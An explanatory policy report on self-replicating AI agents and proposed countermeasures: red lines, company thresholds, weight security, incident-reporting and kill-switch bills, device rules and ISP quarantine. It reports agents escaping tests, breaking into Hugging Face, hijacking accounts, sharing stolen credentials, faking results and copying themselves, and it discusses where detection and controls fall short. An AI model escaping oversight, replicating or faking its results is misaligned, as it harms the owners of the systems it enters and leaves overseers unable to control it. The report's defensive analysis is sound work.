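By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported an AI agent that copied itself from machine to machine outside a laboratory and kept going without its operators. TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* likewise describes AI worms as experiments not yet seen in the field. In a newspaper article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, Inglis said that "several breakout events" over six months had settled whether AI worms are plausible. Those events show that agents can escape from a test and break into well-run companies, which are two of the abilities a replicator needs, but they do not show agents copying themselves.

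OpenAI's agents came closest in scale. Hugging Face described control programs that moved themselves between public services, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that agents used hijacked accounts elsewhere to relay traffic and store data. But the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could stop the agents by stopping the test runs.

Text did spread between the agents. They read the message board, took on goals that others had posted there, and left messages for later readers. This resembles a prompt worm, except that the agents went looking for the messages and nobody had written the messages to spread. It poses a similar problem for containment, because isolating each agent achieves little if they can all write to one shared service.

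The agent that Symantec captured has, on paper, most of the parts of an API-based replicator, including stolen inference and automatic reinfection. But its instructions are to install other software, and the published account does not describe it installing copies of itself. The Google case involves no reported self-copying either.

How soon a provider cuts off stolen inference would greatly affect such a replicator. In one case that Google's incident responders handled, a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials. That is far longer than the 54 minutes per copy in the Palisade chain. Victims of such theft have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total, according to Help Net Security, but the bill makes the theft easier to notice than a quiet infection on a TV box.

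METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The total is sometimes useful as a measure of how often agents misbehave, but it is not a count of near-outbreaks, because it includes behaviour such as faking test results, which has nothing to do with spreading.

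### Outbreaks that never started and infections nobody counted

Lists of famous outbreaks make patching look less effective than it is, because they include only the cases where it failed. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that a worm could have exploited much as WannaCry exploited an earlier one. Nearly a million machines were exposed to the internet at the time, and governments urged owners to install the patch. Criminals later used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no worm appeared. The warnings may have worked, the flaw may have been too unreliable for a worm to exploit, or nobody with the skill may have wanted to write one. A list of outbreaks can't show which explanation is right.

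Comparing networks that differ in one control can partly correct for this, as the Delft researchers did with national clean-up centres. Such comparisons need a reliable count of infections, but most counts are of internet addresses. A whole office can share one address, and a home computer may use dozens in a year. CircleID reports that investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality over its lifetime, although it had at most about one million machines at its peak. The operation in August isolated about 15,000. A press release could give any of these three figures as the botnet's size.

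Other counts are too low. Because of mistakes in the code that picked random addresses, many copies of Slammer never probed the networks researchers were monitoring. Moore and colleagues saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and regard that as a minimum. They add that if the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes, many infected machines might never have been detected.

Slow or quiet software is the least likely to be counted. Sinkholes record only machines that contact them, and decoys record only attackers who come across them. Anthropic found its three incidents by going back through the complete transcripts it had kept of its own tests, but defenders have no such transcripts of a criminal's agent.

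## Proposed limits on AI developers and computing providers

Companies that run AI models, or rent out the computers that run them, can observe far more of an agent's activity than a sinkhole or decoy reveals, and they can stop the agent by closing an account or switching off a machine. Many proposals to limit AI replication therefore place duties on developers and computing providers. Few of these proposals had legal force in December 2026. They are also weak against an agent that runs its own weights on stolen machines, because it needs neither a developer's service nor a rented server.

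### Red lines

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. Their statement, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed, set out several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This red line covered exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories wanted governments to register the most powerful models and to be able to stop the distribution of dangerous ones.

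That wording forbids an ability that models anyone can download now have. In May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to three others after a single instruction. A red line could instead forbid conduct, such as copying to a machine without the owner's consent, which has not been reported outside the laboratory. This would be easier to apply because investigators can establish whether an agent copied itself, whereas a measured ability depends on the tools and number of attempts a tester allows. However, nobody would cross this red line until an unauthorised copy existed.

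Cloud services start copies of software without a person approving each one. A workable rule requiring human approval would therefore have to let a responsible operator approve copies in advance, up to a fixed number.

Others have since repeated the demand. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people had signed when it appeared in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and gave autonomous self-replication as one example of what to prohibit. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which is guidance rather than law, mentions self-replication among the ways AI might escape human control. None of these documents binds developers, so none blocks any step of the replication cycle until a government turns it into a rule.

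### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that showed early signs of autonomous replication. A model would reach this threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and spreading on its own. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published three months later, assigned the highest of its four risk levels to a model that could cover its own costs and replicate with minimal instruction. OpenAI would halt further development at that level. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

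All three companies later dropped or downgraded these thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its own with a checkpoint for general autonomy, roughly the ability to do two to eight hours of a software engineer's work. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing but not automatically stronger safeguards, which Anthropic now tied to a model's ability to automate AI research. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision omitted the replication threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI kept firm thresholds only for dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It moved autonomous replication to a list of topics that needed more research before they could meet those criteria.

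A reasonable argument for the change is that a replicator does its damage through some other ability, such as breaking into hospitals or stealing money, so a company that restricts a model's hacking has already dealt with much of the danger. But replication affects whether anyone can undo the damage, which is one of OpenAI's criteria. Replication has also become easier to measure. Thirteen months after OpenAI's revision, the Palisade researchers were measuring complete chains of copies.

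A threshold that a company sets can keep its own models from getting into other machines or leaving its servers. The company pays for the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the threshold, as these three companies did. The threshold does not restrict capable models that competitors publish.

The European Union has come closest to making such assessments a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the act's preamble lists self-replication among the risks to consider. The European Commission can fine these developers under the act from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to consider self-replication when they assess a model, to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to protect the model's weights. They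 also agree to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model moves its own weights out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

The act presumes systemic risk only if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its earlier Qwen3 models. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, training took 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but on this estimate the strictest duties would not automatically apply to a model that has already copied itself through a chain of machines.

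### Guarding weights and deciding whether to publish them

Guarding unreleased weights prevents both thieves and the model itself from copying them. In 2024 the research institute RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights and described five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations included keeping few copies and giving few people access to them.

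Limits on outgoing bandwidth help protect model weights because the files are so large, though they wouldn't protect something as small as a password. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced such limits on the systems that hold its weights. If a developer restricted unexplained outgoing traffic to 1 Mbit/s, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to copy out, long enough for even a slow security team to notice.

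Securing model weights costs developers money and slows research, because staff who work with the weights every day have to go through more controls. Developers also have a commercial reason to do it, since the weights are among their most valuable assets. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but sets no security standard they must meet.

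Guarding a model's weights serves no purpose once the developer has published them, so a test before publication is the last chance to keep the model out of self-replicating software. Because anyone can retrain a published model, the test has to measure what a hostile user could retrain it to do. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the models after finding that the retrained version stayed below its "high" risk threshold. A developer could test for replication in the same way, using a chain of machines like Palisade's.

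Even a careful test can underestimate what a model will be able to do, because the software around the model keeps improving after the weights are public. Much of the Toronto worm's success came from such software. A developer that measures a 5% success rate per machine cannot guarantee that the rate won't go higher.

Open-weight developers object that a rule should count only the risk a model adds. If equally capable models are already public, withholding another does little to stop criminals and keeps everyone else from using it. Open weights also let outsiders examine a model, let a bank or hospital run it without sending data to another company, and prevent a few firms from controlling access. Hugging Face's investigation supports their case, because an open-weight model did work that commercial models refused.

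The US government has mostly agreed with them. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for sharing advanced models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

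The argument that releasing an open-weight model adds little risk is convincing if the model only matches what people can already download. It does not apply to the first open-weight model that can reliably complete a step that others cannot. And if each developer compares its model only with the last release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one even though no single model looked dangerous when it was published.

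Developers cannot undo a mistaken release of model weights. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the first version of LLaMA, its large language model. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation. A model library can delete its own copy, which would hinder replicators that download their weights instead of carrying them. But all other copies would still work, and each infected machine could send the weights to the next.

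### Identity checks for rented computers

An agent needs an account to run on rented machines, so a know-your-customer check applies at the run step. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records such as names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The rule would have let the department restrict accounts for particular customers or whole countries.

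The proposal was based on an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 and on Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the part about AI training.

RepliBench found in 2025 that AI models could rent servers but had trouble passing identity checks, which is some evidence that the checks work. The agents of late 2026 are more capable, however, and an agent can get a person to open an account for it by paying or deceiving them. The proposed reports would have missed a replicator because they covered training, whereas a replicator rents machines for inference. Providers would bear most of the direct cost. Their domestic customers would also lose some privacy, since a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone.

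A stolen account gets past an identity check because its real owner has already passed, and hijacked devices avoid the check altogether. But anyone with money would probably rather rent computing power. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per processor per hour, the 40 H100s needed to match the Kimwolf botnet's AI output would cost $2,400 a day, and renting them would be much easier than infecting two million TV boxes. Identity checks would therefore hinder the easiest way to get computing power but leave a slower one open.

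### Shutting models down and reporting incidents

Two bills in the US House of Representatives deal with what happens after a model misbehaves. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour and security failures. Both bills cover a model that tries to obtain or move its own weights, though neither names self-replication.

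| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | July 23, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| Companies covered | Those that offer a model through a hosted service or interface, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and whose model took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Developers of models above thresholds that the Commerce Department would set, including anyone who modifies a model enough to cross them |
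| Provision closest to self-replication | A model gains access to its own weights without authorisation | A model tries to move weights out without authorisation |
| Time allowed for a report | 15 days | 7 days, or less if there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm |
| Largest fine | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions | $2 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

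The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or a single suspicious account, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. The fine for defying an order is large enough to matter, since a company that just meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from the model.

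Lieu emphasises that restrictions would come first and a shutdown only as a last resort. The bill asks the secretary to consider intermediate measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. That seems sensible, because hospitals and power companies may depend on the same model that an attacker is misusing. Closing the account that an API-based replicator relies on would stop it without affecting those customers.

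The requirement would have made little difference to the incident that did most to prompt it, because OpenAI could already stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It took OpenAI ten weeks to recognise what they were doing. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports an interview in which Lieu argued that the bill is urgent because closed-weight models are already hacking other companies. The bill could stop those models, but not copies of an open-weight model on other people's servers.

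Small models would also fall outside the bill. By the estimate above, training Qwen3.6-27B took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. An H100 performing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about four million hours, which would cost roughly $10 million at $2.50 an hour. The bill's threshold is ten times that amount. The threshold could come down, because the secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available, but lowering it would not make a published model easier to switch off.

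The Kill Switch Act leaves a more avoidable gap by excluding incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill limits the term to work in a controlled environment. It does not define other structured testing. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all began in tests, so a company could argue that the bill did not apply to them. The natural reply is that testing ends when the agent enters a stranger's computer, but the bill does not specify this, so it would have to be argued after an incident.

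Moran's reporting bill handles this better. It exempts behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce, but only if customers are not using the model and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in customer use. It also requires reports of near misses that ended well only because of luck or someone else's action. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using the unauthorised message board. If the bill had been in force and the team had understood what it saw, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

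Companies might hesitate to report on themselves, so the bill keeps the reports out of lawsuits and prevents the government from using them to regulate or penalise the developer. Exceptions allow the reports to be used to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The developer would still be liable if investigators established the facts independently. This protection probably makes early reports more likely, but it also leaves regulators with information they cannot always act on.

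Reports filed on such deadlines would come too late to contain a fast outbreak. A replicator that doubles every three days would grow fivefold in seven days and 32-fold in fifteen. If it doubled every 38 hours, as the Toronto worm did, it would grow 21-fold in seven days. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require incident reports within 72 hours, according to the analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would also create a public register of the largest developers. Three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident do not require harm to have occurred. A report within three days could still help other companies look for the same agent on their systems.

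PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu's bill as in committee, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the last action on Moran's bill as its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. ExecutiveGov reports that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Some states have moved faster, and *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, points to AI oversight laws in California, New York and Illinois.

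### Banning the precursors of superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide published *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

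The part of the bill relevant to replication is a list of six "precursor" characteristics, any one of which would make a system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) says that one is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), includes subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks among the capabilities that the new department would remove, but does not mention self-replication. The hacking characteristic would cover an agent that spreads by breaking into machines, so the omission would matter mainly for an agent that only rented servers and copied itself to them.

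Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that, as its sponsors describe it, the bill would outlaw models already in use. The same objection applies to the Beijing statement. Supporters of the bill might answer that it is meant to stop development before any harm occurs.

The ban would also apply to possession, so unlike the other measures, it could reach people who have already downloaded a prohibited model. The penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations, might persuade companies and universities to delete their copies. They would have less effect on criminals and none on people abroad, and the police would have to find files that look like any other large download. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made inoperative,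 but it would need to know where they are.

A narrower American proposal, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* from the office of Rep. Sherman, does mention self-replication. It describes a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to develop ways of monitoring AI systems for self-replication and self-preservation and of preventing both. It would fund research at taxpayers' expense and would not restrict anyone. Better tests would still make most of the other measures easier to apply, because thresholds depend on accurate measurement.

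Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban superintelligent systems and monitor their "precursors", a word it uses differently from the American bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that these precursors are resources and inputs that developers could use to build such a system. A limit on large quantities of computing power would do little against a small model that is already finished.

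### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights under export control for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to most countries. The rule made exceptions for trusted allies and for data centres that met security conditions. Companies were due to begin complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it burdened American companies and offended countries that it placed in a lower tier.

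The rule would have restricted the copying of model weights, but mainly by companies that knowingly ship them abroad. It would have done little to stop thieves or a model that copied itself out, since neither would apply for a licence. The security conditions for foreign data centres might have been more useful, because they would have made theft harder where companies store extra copies. AI developers and cloud companies would have had more paperwork and lost foreign business.

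Every open-weight model in the replication tests, whatever its size, would have been exempt from the American licence requirement. Removing that exemption would achieve little for models already published, because people in many countries hold copies. It could delay the foreign release of a new American model, but the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests came from a Chinese company, which an American licence would not cover.

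### What remains when a replicator runs on stolen machines

Once an agent that carries an open-weight model is spreading through unsecured servers, identity checks, account closures and export licensing do not lower its contact rate or shorten the time an infection lasts. The agent has no customer account for a provider to check or close, and it spreads without anyone applying for an export licence. Its developer has already published the weights and cannot stop it, so stricter penalties for developers would not help at that stage either.

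The measures can still affect which models an attacker has. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% of all runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72%, although Claude was installing another model's weights. If each copy tries four machines, a 27% success rate gives about 1.1 new copies per copy, and a single original leads to about two copies in the tenth generation. A 72% rate gives 2.9 new copies per copy and about 39,000 in the tenth generation. Real networks would soon run out of easy targets, but the difference is large enough to justify guarding the better weights and testing a model before publishing it. The benefit lasts only until an open-weight model reaches the same level, so its value depends on whether owners and manufacturers use the time to secure their machines.

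API-based replicators are easier to shut down. If every copy relies on one stolen account, the provider can stop them all at once by closing it, without finding the infected machines or persuading their owners to act. Acting quickly matters mainly because it limits the damage done before the account is closed. At one doubling every 54 minutes, the pace of the Palisade chain, an agent that never failed would have about ten copies after three hours. In the roughly 24 hours it took to revoke the leaked credentials in Google's case, it could in theory double 26 times, to more than 60 million copies, though it would run out of targets or exhaust the account's limits long before that.

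A replicator that uses a hosted AI model through stolen accounts can survive by stealing more of them. The threshold from epidemic models then applies to accounts as well as machines. The replicator lasts only if the copies using one account obtain, on average, more than one new working account before the provider closes the old one. Providers can lower that average by detecting unusual use within hours, and their customers can lower it by capping spending on each credential and keeping credentials off machines that do not need them. An attacker can escape this limit by switching to an open-weight model, but then needs machines powerful enough to run it.

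## Proposed limits on devices and networks, up to an emergency shutdown

Rules for device makers, network owners and internet providers can slow a replicator even when it runs on hijacked machines, because the rules affect the machines it has to enter and the connections it has to use. The proposals range from banning factory passwords to switching off the internet. The mild measures are inexpensive, but most of them have to be in place before an outbreak. The drastic ones would do enormous damage and might not work.

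### Security rules for devices

Since April 29, 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to most consumer devices that connect to the internet. Each device must have its own password or let the owner choose one. The maker must also publish a contact for people who find security flaws, and state how long it will supply updates. The act sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by announcing a very short one. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

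The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to ship products in a secure configuration and to fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The act entered into force on December 10, 2024, but its main duties begin only on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.

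The two laws might treat the devices in Anthropic's eight-device trial differently. A ban on shared passwords may not cover a maintenance connection that requires no password, but a duty to ship a secure configuration does.

No published study appears to have measured whether either law has reduced infections, but laboratory tests show why factory passwords matter. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven devices with Mirai, restarted them to clear the infection, and put them back online with their factory settings. Mirai reinfected six of them, in average times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes.

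The seventh device, a camera, stayed uninfected for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password. Luck may also have played a part. If Mirai picked at random from its 60 or so combinations, the camera had roughly a one-in-five chance of lasting that long, even with the delay. A login delay gives the owner more time, but a unique password protects the device better because Mirai tries only the combinations on its list.

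The larger problem is the devices people already own. Products sold in the EU before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless somebody substantially modifies them. A replicator that doubles every three days and goes unnoticed on each machine for ten days spreads from each machine to 2.3 others. To bring that below one, the number of vulnerable devices would have to fall by 57%. If devices last seven years and owners replace them at a steady rate, this would take about four years, until late 2031, even if every new device in the world were secure.

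Disconnecting old devices would be quicker, but their owners would lose products that still work. Longer support also costs makers money, which they will probably recover through higher prices.

### Controls inside organisations

A company can protect its own network sooner, starting with segmentation, which limits how many other machines each machine can reach. An outbreak dies out only if each infected machine can reach at most 16 others at Claude Opus 4's success rate in the Palisade tests, three at Qwen3.6-27B's and one at Claude Opus 4.6's. Segments therefore have to become much smaller as agents improve. This is hard to do with file servers and administrators' computers, which have to connect to almost every other machine.

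An EU regulation of October 2024 already requires cloud providers, data centres and several other kinds of digital business to segment their networks in line with their own risk assessments.

Egress filtering works best if the organisation blocks all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. Keeping the list up to date takes work, especially for programmers, who need to download software from many places. Each approved connection is also a possible way out, as the package service was for OpenAI's agents.

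Short-lived credentials limit what an agent can do with a stolen login. If a credential expires after 15 minutes, an agent that finds it in a file an hour later cannot use it. It also wouldn't have been much use on the message board where OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials over several weeks. But every system then depends on the service that issues new credentials, so a failure there can stop the whole company. An agent that controls a machine with permission to request new credentials can also request them itself.

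A cap on copies has to apply to the whole family of agents. If each agent may start three others, the tenth generation can have 59,049 members. A cap of 20 copies per operator, counted by the cloud provider or another outside system, prevents this. An operator with a sudden rise in customers would have to request more copies, which would slow its expansion somewhat.

An agent identifier is a credential that names the person or organisation responsible for an agent. If each copy has its own identifier, linked to that of the agent that started it, an operator or a service can block one copy or every copy descended from the same agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, lists standards for such identifiers among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

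The study distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can impose any of these controls. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control the others' agents on its own. The third is the open internet, where nobody has overall authority.

Identifiers would be weakest on services open to the public. A criminal's agent could present a stolen identifier, present none, or pretend to be a person using a browser. Services could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to tell agents from people. The surest way to do that is to make people prove who they are, which would end anonymous use of those services. A company could refuse unidentified agents on its internal network with little loss of anonymity, since it already knows which agents and employees should be there.

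### Quarantine by internet providers

Households have no security department, but their internet providers can see some signs of infection and cut a connection. In October 2010 Scott Charney, then head of computer security at Microsoft, proposed a system modeled on public health. KrebsOnSecurity (2010) reported that a computer would present a "health certificate" showing whether it had current updates, security software and no obvious infection. The provider would notify a customer whose updates were missing, and could slow the connection if the computer was sending malicious traffic or the owner refused to show a certificate.

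Charney wanted special hardware to make the certificates hard to forge, and rules against using the system to look for offences such as copyright infringement. The proposal left open who would pay.

Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, thought quarantining infected computers was worth considering, but set out conditions in *Internet Quarantines*, published on Schneier on Security. The infection must be easy to recognise, the quarantine must hold, the share of computers that need isolating must be small, and the benefits must exceed the costs. Private networks had met these conditions because worm authors had no reason to get around a few scattered quarantines. If whole countries used quarantines, worm authors would design ways around them.

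Schneier also asked who would decide which computers to isolate and who would hear appeals. Film and music companies would want to use isolation against piracy too. Some people need their connection for telephone calls or medical devices. In a comment that Schneier added to the essay, a reader described the same limit on timing as the epidemic models show.

Charney dropped provider quarantine within months. *Microsoft Tells Broadband ISPs NOT to Ban Malware Infected PCs* (MarkJ, 2011) reports that Charney told a conference in February 2011 that customers might not want their computers scanned and that the plan put a heavy burden on providers. He also described a hypothetical person having a heart attack whose computer required four updates before it would connect an emergency call. AFP's *Fight computer viruses like epidemics* (2011) describes the replacement, a voluntary certificate that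 banks and other businesses could ask for. MarkJ pointed out that malware would soon be able to make an infected computer look healthy.

### A trial of quarantine

Some providers adopted quarantine anyway, and Çetin and colleagues tested it at a European provider with several million customers. A quarantined customer who opened a browser saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. The connection still reached 41 approved sites, including online banks, webmail and sources of security software. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost this option after repeated quarantines. The provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days.

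From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to one of three groups. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if the researchers' sensors detected no sign of Mirai on the connection for the next 21 days.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with instructions on screen and by email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
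| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine worked better than no notice, and email made no measurable difference. The size of quarantine's benefit is uncertain because the groups were small. A standard calculation puts it between about 2 and 34 percentage points.

Three-quarters of the customers who received no notice also got rid of the infection, at least partly because Mirai disappears when a device restarts. In the provider's business network, where devices probably stay on for longer, only 58% were clean after two weeks without notice. An AI replicator that keeps its weights in permanent storage would survive a restart, so fewer customers would get rid of it by accident.

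Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five had Mirai again in the following five months, although the devices in the laboratory caught it within an hour. Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few infections returned. Many customers misunderstood the problem, and about a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does not remove Mirai from a camera. But some 40% said they had disconnected a device, which does work.

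Quarantine also disrupted customers. Of the 97 in the earlier group, 13% complained about the disruption and 19% said they could not work. Complaints were rarer in the trial itself, where the instructions were clearer. About half of all quarantined customers called the help desk, which the provider has to pay for. Çetin and colleagues found that only a fraction of providers had a quarantine system, and suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks. More than 87% of the Mirai addresses they observed worldwide belonged to consumer broadband providers, so a duty on those companies would cover most of the infected addresses.

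Detection is the weaker part of the system. The provider relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, which typically listed only about a tenth as many infected addresses as the researchers' own sensors. If the reports caught a random tenth of infections each day, an infected machine would go unnoticed for ten days on average, too long to stop a replicator that doubles every three days. Sensors of this kind also rely on worms probing addresses indiscriminately, so they might miss an agent that chooses its targets.

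Providers have also quarantined customers who are vulnerable but not infected, one of the extensions Schneier asked about. Çetin (2019) studied this practice at a provider where 1,688 customers were running services that attackers could misuse to flood other networks with traffic. Quarantining customers at this stage might prevent more infections than waiting until they are infected, but it cuts off people whose equipment has not yet done any harm.

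### Looking for model weights in transit

A provider might instead look for model weights being copied to a new machine. It would do better to watch uploads than downloads, because downloading a small model at home looks much like streaming a film. Large uploads from a home are less common, although backups and home videos produce them too.

Suppose a provider has five million customers and raises an alarm whenever a home sends more than 4 gigabytes to one address in a day. If 1% of customers do this for ordinary reasons, the provider gets 50,000 false alarms a day. If 100 homes are infected and each sends one copy that day, about one alarm in 500 is real. A replicator could avoid raising an alarm by sending its file in pieces over several days, and copies under 4 gigabytes would not raise one at all.

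Such monitoring would also affect every customer, because a provider has to record which addresses each household exchanges data with, and how much, to apply the rule. Those records can reveal a good deal about people's work, health and acquaintances, even without the content of their messages. The EU's highest court struck down the bloc's data-retention law in 2014 because it required companies to keep records of nearly everyone's communications, and it has since restricted similar national laws.

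Data centres are a better place than households to look for large transfers, because they have fewer customers, powerful models have larger weight files, and the companies already measure traffic to bill for it. A hosting company could ask a customer about an unexpected 119-gigabyte transfer without monitoring any households. Many such transfers would still be legitimate, because customers move models and datasets every day.

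### Shutting down a country's internet

Governments have cut whole countries off from the internet, though usually to suppress protests. Egypt did so for about five days from January 28, 2011, and *Not Like an Egyptian* (2015) recounts that even more people then took to the streets of Cairo. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put the direct cost at about $90 million, excluding wider damage to business. Some connections survived because one provider stayed online for the first few days and people dialled in to foreign providers by telephone.

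Iran's shutdown of November 2019 was more selective. It cut the country's connectivity to about 5% of its usual level for several days, while many domestic services kept working. This did less damage at home, but a similar shutdown would not stop a replicator from spreading inside the country.

Even ignoring that, a rough calculation suggests that such a shutdown would be useful in few outbreaks. If 5% of connections remain and the contact rate falls in proportion, the reproduction number of Code Red with daily cleaning falls from 72 to 3.6, so the worm still spreads. The slow replicator's reproduction number falls from 2.3 to about 0.1, which stops it, but detecting infections in four days instead of ten would also have done so without disconnecting anyone else.

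A shutdown also interferes with repair, as disconnection did during the Morris worm outbreak. The problem would be worse now, because modern computers depend on the internet to receive fixes.

The Egyptian shutdown also influenced American legislation. In 2010, three senators proposed a cybersecurity bill that critics said would give the president an internet "kill switch". Bloomberg (2011) reported that after the Egyptian shutdown, the senators introduced a new version that forbade the president to shut down the internet in a national crisis.

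### Options for a global emergency

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of the US government. It covers only measures that might work globally and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Each measure depends on demanding assumptions.

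| Measure | What it would do | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | The largest network operators stop telling other networks how to reach them | The US could control nearly all of these operators at once and act quickly, and the AI could not arrange fast routes through smaller networks |
| Disabling domain names | The root servers, on which the system for looking up internet addresses depends, stop answering | The US could control all 12 organisations that run them, stored copies of their data would not be enough, and the AI would need domain names |
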